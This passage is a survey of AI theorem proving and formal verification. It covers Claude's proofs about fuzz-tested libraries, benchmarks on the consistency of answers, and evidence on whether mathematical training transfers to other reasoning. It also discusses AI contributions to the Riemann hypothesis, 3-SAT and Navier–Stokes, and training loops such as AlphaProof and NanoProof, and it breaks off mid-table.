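Formal proofs can also show that a program behaves as specified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. This testing can find bugs but cannot rule out others, whereas a proof covers every input its statement allows.

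Claude proved that 239 test programs built from these libraries finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 per test program. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

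The guarantees hold for inputs under 64 megabytes and for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not show that a library computes the right answer, or that it is safe when another program uses it differently.

The project shows that general-purpose models can produce useful formal proofs well outside pure mathematics. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because Claude had also trained on a lot of computer code, and Anthropic did not compare it with a version that lacked either kind of training. Software verification also has an exact checker, so success there does not test how these models reason when no program can reject their mistakes.

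### Easy questions and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models, without tools, on everyday questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

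Each model answered every question six times. If c of n answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from them are all correct is

pass^4 = [c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)].

With five correct answers out of six, pass^4 is 1/3, while pass@4, which needs only one correct answer, is 1. Multiplying pass^4 across the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

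| Model | One answer correct | All 16 in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Whether a model failed often depended on a detail of the question. Among the 12 best models, a family with any wrong answers usually had them on only one of its four questions. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three. This resembles the sensitivity to presentation that Yuan and colleagues looked for, but is based on far more data. However, Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer such failures.

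About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, which is not the kind of reasoning failure that matters for theorem proving. On mathematical and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 98.3% of the time. The most relevant errors, about 8% of the wrong answers, occurred when a model relied on recall instead of the problem as stated. It either accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle even though the question had changed an essential condition.

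People are not perfectly consistent either. Four people tried the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Strong models still make surprising mistakes on the exam, but Kelly and colleagues did not test people repeatedly, so the results do not show that people are more reliable on these questions overall.

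### Whether mathematical training improves other reasoning

To find out whether mathematical training improves reasoning in other domains, researchers need to train copies of the same model in different ways, because comparing finished models cannot show what caused their differences.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first audited more than 20 published models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly in other areas. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over. Models trained to imitate worked solutions often became worse at ordinary language tasks, while gains from reinforcement learning carried over more consistently.

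For a controlled test, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. In the imitation version, the model learned from solutions by a larger model, keeping only those with correct final answers. In the reinforcement version, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The figures below are averages over four tests in each group:

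| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Imitation and reinforcement both appear to improve other reasoning, mostly because of one planning test, on which the untrained model scored 10.7 and both trained versions scored above 65. The average on the remaining tests, of science, programming and medical knowledge, was 36.6 before training, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after reinforcement, so only reinforcement brought a substantial overall benefit outside mathematics and planning. The programming score was 29.7 before training, 21.9 after imitation and 40.6 after reinforcement.

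A likely explanation is that reinforcement makes some of the model's own answers more probable, whereas imitation makes it write more like another model. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's output probabilities and internal activity less than imitation did. The words whose ranking shifted most under reinforcement included connectives such as "but" and "so".

This is evidence that training on checkable mathematics can help elsewhere. But the improvement may come partly from learning to finish answers properly, not only from better reasoning, because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions in the expected way. For instance, it scored only 10 on a test of questions about a conversation.

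This experiment also based its rewards on final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer through an invalid argument. Huan and colleagues therefore did not test whether learning to write formal proofs has the same effect. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Solvers to Research* that informal and formal benchmarks test different things, so gains on final answers do not demonstrate an ability to write formal proofs. MathAdv's results suggest equal caution about inferring final-answer ability from gains in formal proving.

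The nearest evidence on formal proofs comes from three stages of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in MathAdv:

| Stage | Lean proofs | Final answers | Choice of theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| After imitation | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| After reinforcement | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |

As the model got better at formal proofs, it also solved more problems in ordinary mathematical language, but only nine more out of 81. Its ability to choose a relevant theorem fell sharply during imitation and hardly recovered. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation does more damage to other abilities. But nobody trained a matching copy on informal mathematics for comparison. The multiple-choice test also accepted only a letter in a fixed format, so some of the fall in choosing theorems may be a failure to follow instructions.

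Developers have more direct experience of using informal reasoning to help formal proving than the reverse. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model that writes Lean outlines divided into lemmas, to connect proofs in ordinary language with formal ones. It presents Lean as a way for models to practice at scale with reliable feedback, and reports that formal proving has narrowed the gap with informal reasoning. This result does not show whether practice in Lean improved the model's reasoning without Lean.

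No controlled study isolates the effect of training on formal proofs on reasoning in other domains. Such a study could start with three copies of one model. Researchers would reward one copy for Lean proofs and another for correct final answers to the same problems, and give the third no further mathematical training. They would then compare all three on unfamiliar problems in subjects such as law or medicine, with no proof checker available.

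## General-purpose models that use a proof checker as a tool

Many of the theorems that AI systems have proved since mid-2025 came from general-purpose models that use Lean as a tool, with no separate program searching through proof states. These results bear on whether hard theorems require a specialised prover or other software built for proofs.

| | Specialised prover | General-purpose model with Lean |
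|---|---|---|
| Training | Mainly Lean proofs, often with a reward when Lean accepts one | Text, code and problems of many kinds, including some formal proofs |
| Use of computation | Many attempts at one formal statement, or a search through proof states | Fewer and much longer attempts, with notes, literature searches and revisions |
| Role of the checker | Supplies the training reward and picks out the successful attempt | Reports errors along the way, or only confirms an argument the model already has |

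Some systems fall between the two columns. Seed-Prover 1.5, for instance, is a specialised prover whose training included practice in calling tools.

Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe one version of this arrangement. Their first agent, Rethlas, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It is GPT-5.4 running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with written instructions for seven activities, including trying toy examples, looking for counterexamples, splitting a problem into subgoals and working out why earlier plans failed. The model chooses which to do and when, and it can search 13.6 million mathematical statements from research papers. A second copy of GPT-5.4 checks each draft and returns criticisms. Once it accepts a draft, another agent, Archon, translates the proof into Lean.

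With essentially no human involvement, the system solved a commutative algebra problem that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. The search engine found a technical result by Jensen that became a key part of the proof. Archon then filled nontrivial gaps in the written argument while translating it into Lean, so this stage also involved some mathematics.

People designed these aids for mathematics, and the aids can make a difference. On a question about algebraic groups, Rethlas found a proof, whereas the web version of GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer model with its own agent system, gave a completely incorrect one. This is only one example. But even if the aids were essential, they would still be much less specialized than AlphaGeometry's engine. The written advice would suit a student in any branch of mathematics, and neither the advice nor the search engine can derive a theorem.

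### From competitions to open problems

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google's model, Gemini Deep Think, worked purely in natural language. A year earlier, AlphaProof had reached silver-medal level with proofs in Lean. Also in 2025, the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five problems, and ByteDance's formal system solved four. People had to rewrite the problems for these systems, which then needed days to solve them.

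In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected that models often write several solutions and submit the best, which human contestants can't do. The olympiad's president said the olympiad could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they used and whether people had helped. In a parallel test, publicly available models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did not produce a single completely correct solution. Ju and colleagues cite a later system that solved five of the six problems by having models of this kind check and revise their own work. The procedure used to run a model can therefore greatly affect its score.

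Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam Competition with Lean proofs, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. A difference of one problem is little evidence of which system is better. But Numina-Lean-Agent relied on Claude Code, so a general-purpose model with the right tools could at least match a specialised prover on these problems.

By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research. One was on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then reported that an internal version of its Astra model had produced results on ten open problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the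 solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated the arguments into Lean.

In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described frontier AI systems as "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". Within a few months, AI systems alone or people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 (21%) of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October as counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases.

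Totals like these do not show who had the ideas. Three of the best-known results differ greatly in this respect.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, the proof came out of months of work with Claude. He says it descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems.

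Stepanov's argument bounds the number of points on a curve. In simplified form, suppose a polynomial of degree D is zero at each of N points, and each zero has multiplicity m, meaning that it counts as m roots. A polynomial has at most as many roots as its degree, so

N · m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

With D = 1,000, ordinary zeros give a bound of 1,000 points, while zeros of multiplicity 10 give a bound of 100, so high multiplicity makes the method powerful. Derivatives can be used to detect multiplicity in polynomials, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge needed a substitute.

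He started from a simpler "toy setting" that contained two quite different ideas, and set out to combine them. He then directed the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. This led the two of them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Each lift in a chain would play a role similar to that of multiplicity.

The quantity to control was the sum of log p over every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10 the sum is about 7.8, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that it never differs from X by much more than √X. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should contain √X theta lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. He expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", although he added that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else. √X was a natural length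 to try because it already appears in the hypothesis, but proposing a chain that grows without limit was a bolder step.

Alpöge's timeline begins with a version of Stepanov's method on October 6, 2026, and shows a definite switch to the sum over prime powers on October 20. He released the proof a month later. He also acknowledges a debt to OpenAI's mathematical results, one of which he had recognized as Stepanov's argument without multiplicity.

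A human expert supplied the overall approach and much of the early direction. Claude supplied at least one decisive idea and did much of the technical work, including in an area where Alpöge says he has little mastery. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. This is one participant's account, and Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. The account is still better evidence of who suggested what than the finished proof, which doesn't record it.

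Alpöge describes the Lean code as a formalization of the argument, completed before the release.

In an earlier attempt with less human direction, Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis as asked, but improved on related work as a by-product. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and Alpöge and a colleague examined them. The contrast suggests that Alpöge's later guidance mattered, although the model may also have improved in the meantime.

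### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has at most three parts, as in "x or y or not z". Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time for such problems is exponential. More exactly, the hypothesis is that for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every case of 3-SAT in 2^(δn) steps.

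Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. The notation o(n) means that the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. For example, n/log₂ n, which is not the paper's bound, is about 10% of n when n is a thousand and about 5% when n is a million. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, 2026. People had posed the question, but according to Anthropic, the model wrote 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result now has a Lean proof. The paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects from satisfiability to tensors and octonions. The paper's page gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

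An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it will never speed up a practical computation. Szeider also found that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

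### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", with its velocity growing without bound in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem allows.

The idea of using a force came from people. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. The paper says that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. Quanta describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

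OpenAI used far more computation here than Anthropic reported for 3-SAT. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), about 10,000 agents ran at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is an average of about 13 million tokens per agent, close to the total for the run that solved 3-SAT. The agents reached their result after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison.

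The dispute over credit concerns what OpenAI knew when it started. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working privately with Alpöge for about a year, using Claude, Codex and other models. They also built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The two sides give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up results for the related Euler and Boussinesq equations |
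| August 22 | Lean verifies the first of their AI-generated proofs |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved, and launches its agents |
| September 3 | Buckmaster contacts OpenAI after hearing that news of his progress has reached the company |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents reach their result |
| September 8 | Buckmaster makes his results public, and OpenAI announces its own hours later |

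Live Science reports that Buckmaster said in a public statement that the word "forced" had been "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to other research, and Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company has denied all the allegations.

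OpenAI's agents started before Buckmaster made contact, but after he and Alpöge had their first results and after rumours had reached the company, so the dates don't settle the matter. Anyone could have read the earlier papers on forcing, so the agents did not have to invent that approach, whatever OpenAI had heard. The rumours were also useful because they suggested that problems of this kind could be solved.

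In a Computational Complexity post about the two projects, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean to time-stamp a theorem, claiming it before they can explain it properly. Buckmaster held back another result because its Lean verification was unfinished. In these projects, the checker therefore affected both when people announced results and whether others believed them.

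### Does success need narrow machinery?

In these cases, general-purpose models contributed central arguments in number theory, the theory of computation and the study of fluids, without a deduction engine built for one subject like AlphaGeometry's. In the 3-SAT and Navier–Stokes cases, they found the argument before the Lean proof existed. At that stage, the model or other copies of it had to find most of its mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues' account, in which a model guesses and an external checker rejects errors, does not describe this stage well.

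These successes are strong evidence against the claim that proving hard theorems requires specialized systems. People can still argue that the models contributed less than it appears, or that their skill may not extend beyond mathematics.

A few human suggestions can remove most of the difficulty of finding a proof. Suppose a proof has 15 steps, and a model has a 9/10 chance of choosing correctly at 13 of them but only a 1/1,000 chance at each of the other two. The model would need about four million attempts on average to complete the proof. If a person supplied the two hard steps, it would need about four.

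This reply is strongest for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work. It also applies to Navier–Stokes, because people had already published the basic strategy. A reader commenting on Fortnow's post argues that finding the right approach to explore is the hardest part of research, and that once people know it, agents with a checker can do the rest. The reply does not apply to the 3-SAT algorithm, for which Anthropic reports no human input.

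It also doesn't seem to fit most of OpenAI's October results. The company says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt included a useful hint.

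**Very large numbers of attempts.** This reply clearly applies to Navier–Stokes, where ten thousand agents could pursue many variants of an idea, but it is much weaker for 3-SAT. There are 64 million sequences of six choices among 20 options, so the 14 million tokens used for 3-SAT could not list them all even if each token were a complete attempt. The 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would be too few to list every sequence of nine choices. Both proofs are far longer than these sequences, so neither run could have succeeded by blind enumeration. The extra computation could help only if the agents were already exploring sensible possibilities.

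The October results also needed little computation. Leech and colleagues estimate an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use per result, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.

**Selective reporting.** Companies announce successes more readily than failures. Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's earlier set of ten solutions represented at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company had tried. For the October release, the number of attempts is known. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a rate of about 9%. Counting only full solutions, which make up 63% of those results, lowers the rate to about 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate with 45% in an earlier announcement, so these rates are hard to interpret without the list of problems attempted.

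These failures matter a great deal for judging how reliable the models are, but less for judging whether the successes were luck. Even if selective reporting hides thousands of failures, blind guessing cannot account for hundreds of proofs. If a method had one chance in a billion of solving each problem, an effort covering 4,000 problems would have about one chance in 250,000 of solving even one.

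Of the three cases, this reply applies most to 3-SAT, because Anthropic's provenance statement gives the size of the successful run but not the number of unsuccessful ones. But an OpenAI model solved the same problem in the same month, which makes a lucky accident less likely. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI did disclose the wider effort. It used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, and more than half went to problems other than the one it announced. For the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic had already published an account of Claude's earlier failure.

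**Mathematics is unusually checkable.** This reply applies to all three cases. A model can test a conjecture on small examples, look up an exact theorem and often recognize a contradiction. Its developers can reward it for correct answers during training. Before anyone relies on the result, a kernel can determine whether the proof is valid. These advantages remain even when the model finds the argument without Lean.

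Checkability alone does not explain how a model finds a useful idea. In an example from Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), OpenAI's October solutions apply a trick developed by the mathematician Roman Sauer to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a different field called ergodic theory. The model may have recalled Sauer's papers, but it still had to select the trick for two very different purposes. This looks more like purposeful choice than like adapting the proof of a similar theorem.

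Such choices range across much of mathematics, while a geometry prover covers only a small part of it. It is unclear whether they would be as good in a subject without exact checks. Even in the October release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within days. Mathematicians could identify those errors because a proof either has a gap or does not. In many other subjects, an equally plausible mistake might never be found.

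## Learning from one's own checked proofs

A proof checker can do more than reject a model's mistakes. Every proof that passes is also a new worked example, and a model can train on it. The usual way of doing this is expert iteration, a loop of five steps:

1. **Attempt.** The current model tries to prove every statement x in a collection, usually several times.
2. **Check.** The proof assistant accepts or rejects each attempt y.
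3. **Keep.** The training program stores the accepted pairs (x, y) and discards the rest.
4. **Train.** The program adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise Σ log p_θ(y | x) over the stored pairs.
5. **Repeat** with the improved model.

The "expert" is the model combined with search or many attempts. It proves more theorems than the model does in one try. The model learns to imitate this expert, and the improved model makes the next expert stronger.

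Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are valid. If it trained on all of them, nine examples in ten would be invalid, and it would only learn to write what it already writes. With a sound checker, every stored example is valid, however unreliable the model. For a single statement, perfect training on the stored attempts would give

p_new(y | x) = p(y | x) · r(y) / J,

where r(y) is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise, and J is the probability that one attempt passes. With J = 0.1, each valid proof becomes ten times as likely and each invalid one disappears. Real training only approximates this, and the model can still make mistakes on other statements.

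The formula also implies that if p(y | x) is 0, it stays 0, so repeating the loop on one theorem cannot produce a proof that the model would never write. Such a proof has to come from a search that goes beyond the model's usual guesses, or from practice on other theorems.

Checking does not remove clumsy proofs either. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe an open prover that once used thirty tactics to prove that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), when three were enough. Most of the thirty rearranged the formula to no purpose. Their program therefore deletes redundant tactics before it stores a proof. In a representative run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

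### From GPT-f to HyperTree Proof Search

GPT-f, an OpenAI prover that wrote each proof step as text, first learned by imitating human proofs. OpenAI later trained it on the results of its own searches. *REAL-Prover* (2025) lists its score on the miniF2F test set as 36.6%, with 64 searches per problem. Each search could expand up to 512 proof states and try eight tactics at each, so GPT-f could try at most about 262,000 tactics per problem.

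HyperTree Proof Search, Meta's 2022 system, based its search on that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. It treated the subgoals of a proof as separate problems and kept training its model on the proofs it found. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model had 600 million parameters and the system solved 41.0% of miniF2F in 64 attempts per problem. The two systems used different search methods and budgets, so it is unclear which change produced the 4.4-point gain.

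### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof runs the same kind of loop on far more problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains its parts in more detail.

A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean. Many translations were inaccurate, but the system could still practice on them because each was a definite mathematical claim.

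AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a translation that is false, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, can still yield a training example.

A single neural network reads the proof state and outputs both probabilities for the next tactic and an estimate of how many steps remain. It has 3 billion parameters, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind project. (Chen and Jiang give 30 billion, probably by mistake.) Before the loop starts, the network trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematics, then on pairs of proof states and tactics from human-written Lean proofs.

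Each tactic costs one point, so the network learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, all of them need proofs, and the cost of the goal is

cost(goal) = 1 + max(cost(subgoal 1), cost(subgoal 2), …).

If one half of "A and B" needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the cost is 8. Taking the maximum instead of the sum makes the estimate depend on the hardest part.

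**The search.** AlphaProof uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of proof states by repeating a short cycle, called a simulation:

1. Starting from the theorem, the program follows promising tactics until it reaches a state that it has not fully explored.
2. The network proposes several tactics there, and Lean runs them. Those that work lead to new states.
3. The network estimates the difficulty of the state.
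4. The program uses this estimate to update every state on the path back to the theorem.

To pick a tactic a in the first step, the program balances how good it looks against how little the search has tried it. In simplified form,

score(a) = V(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where V(a) is the value of the resulting state on a scale from 0 to 1, P(a) is the network's probability for the tactic, N counts visits to the current state, n(a) counts how often the search has taken this tactic, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 0.5 and N = 100. A tactic with V = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 80 visits scores about 0.63. One with V = 0.5, P = 0.3 and only 9 visits scores 0.65, so the search tries it next, although it currently looks worse.

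When a goal splits into subgoals, the program instead turns to the one that looks hardest, because proofs of the easy ones are useless if that one fails.

During training, a scheduling program sends statements to many copies of the prover. It favors statements that the system has not solved or solves only sometimes, and gives more simulations to those the system has repeatedly failed to solve. The network trains on the states and tactics from each successful proof or disproof, and the copies then use the improved network. Google DeepMind ran this loop for weeks before the 2024 olympiad, and during the contest AlphaProof trained further on variants of the problems.

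### Results without problem-specific training

*Formal Conjectures* tested a slightly improved AlphaProof, without that extra training, on 100 statements with known answers. Half were research results, and the rest were textbook results, basic facts about new definitions and simple tests of those definitions.

| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, one reply without Lean | 22.2% to 38.6% |
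| AlphaProof, 1,000 simulations | 43.1% |
| AlphaProof, 16,000 simulations | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Lean | 59.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna with Lean | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Lean | 68.0% |

AlphaProof did better than every general-purpose model that had to answer at once. But searching 16 times as much raised its score by less than six points, and three general-purpose models that could call Lean did better still. That comparison may overstate the newer models' ability, because they could have seen published proofs of some of the supporting statements. The totals also don't show how many of the 50 research results AlphaProof proved. It proved none of the problems in a separate set of 100 open problems.

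Extra training on a single problem takes a lot of compute. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists AlphaProof at 56.1% on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam Competition problems written in formal languages, with a budget of 500 TPU-days per problem. (A TPU-day is one day of running one TPU, Google's AI chip.) Other systems have since scored higher, and *Eureka* (2026) reports that two entries on the PutnamBench leaderboard stood at 100% in November 2026.

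### Rebuilding the loop with open resources

Neither AlphaProof nor HyperTree Proof Search came with public data or code that others could run. NanoProof is an attempt to rebuild this type of prover with everything public. It has about a billion parameters and was trained from scratch, first on 10 billion tokens of text on mathematics and programming, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. In the loop, it practiced on 96,967 statements that another project had already translated.

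The loop took 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. The finished system solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test set in 16 attempts per problem, compared with 41.0% for HyperTree Proof Search. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof used about 90 times less computation than HyperTree Proof Search. They warn that the comparison mixes different Lean versions and search budgets, and later tools and data also helped.

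They convert AlphaProof's hardware use in the same way:

| Stage of AlphaProof | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Translating the problems | 100,000 |
| Main training loop | 80,000 |
| Extra training on 244 individual problems | 122,000 |

The main loop alone took roughly 17,000 times as much computation as all of NanoProof, and translating the problems took more computation than learning from them. NanoProof avoided translation by using existing statements. An open system can therefore reproduce the mechanism with little computation, but not yet the performance. Kripner and Straka say that NanoProof is not good enough for olympiad or Putnam problems.

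In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) got further by starting from an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained their prover, Reaper-1, on about 25,000 competition problems. The loop used the equivalent of 60 days of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip, which by Kripner and Straka's conversion rates is about 4,000 times less than AlphaProof's main loop used. The 60 days do not include the computing used to train the original language model.

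Wang and colleagues recorded every step of the search before the loop and after four and five stages of it. The rows below the first cover the 151 miniF2F problems that all three versions solved:

| | Before | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 32 attempts | 62.3% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| Average tactics in a proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Average states in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
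| Median length of a tactic, in characters | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Median time to run a tactic, in milliseconds | 12.0 | 15.2 | 43.2 |

By stage 4, the search needed about a fifteenth as many states to solve the same problems. The tactics were hardly longer than before, so the model had become much better at choosing steps. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to guide a search better from its own checked proofs, as well as add to its stock of proofs. The result does not show whether the model chooses steps purposefully or recalls a wider range of patterns.

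Estimating difficulty contributed little to this success. When Wang and colleagues set every estimate to zero, the number of solved problems fell only from 195 to 193 of 244. A separate network that looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib mattered more. Reaper-1 solved 185 problems with one rule-based substitute for this network and 165 with another.

### Problems that the model never solves

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

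1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table applies this to 10,000 equally hard problems, with 100 attempts at each:

| Chance per attempt | Chance in 100 attempts | Problems solved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.4% | 6,340 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 952 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a model makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and each attempt has a 0.001 chance of producing a valid proof, it solves about 952 problems on average. If training on those proofs raises the chance to 0.01, the model solves nearly two-thirds of the problems in the next round. If the initial chance is one in a million, the million attempts produce about one proof, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

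The loop can still reach very hard problems if easier ones lead up to them, because practice on the easier ones may raise p for the harder ones. NanoProof's scheduler therefore concentrates on theorems that the model sometimes proves, and gives less time to those it always proves or has never proved. This saves computing time, but it also gives the model fewer chances to find a first proof of the theorems it has never proved.

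Another way to raise p is to search more in each attempt. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of simulations at each stage, from 512 to 8,192. Over the first four stages, the share of training problems that Reaper-1 solved in one attempt rose from 19.2% to 45.3%. But most of the improvement on miniF2F came in the first stage, and progress had begun to level off by the third and fourth.

### Credit for partial progress

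A failed proof attempt may contain many good steps, but it gets the same reward of 0 as gibberish. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's error reports to score every tactic.

They start from a common method of reinforcement learning, GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each theorem. The score of each attempt compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

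A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Kim and Yun add a second score for individual tactics. In a failed proof, every tactic before the first error gets the value d₁, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get d₂. The later tactics count as failures even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them as continuations of a broken proof. The program then subtracts the group's success rate from each value and applies the result to the first token of the tactic.

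Suppose, for illustration, that d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = −0.5, and that an eight-tactic attempt fails at the sixth tactic. If every attempt in the group failed, tactics 1 to 5 get 0.2 and tactics 6 to 8 get −0.5, so the model is updated even when the theorem goes unsolved. If half the group succeeded, these values fall to −0.3 and −1.0. Legal steps that led nowhere deserve less credit on an easier theorem.

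Kim and Yun trained two existing provers in this way and tested them on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems:

| Starting model and attempts | miniF2F, before → after | ProofNet, before → after |
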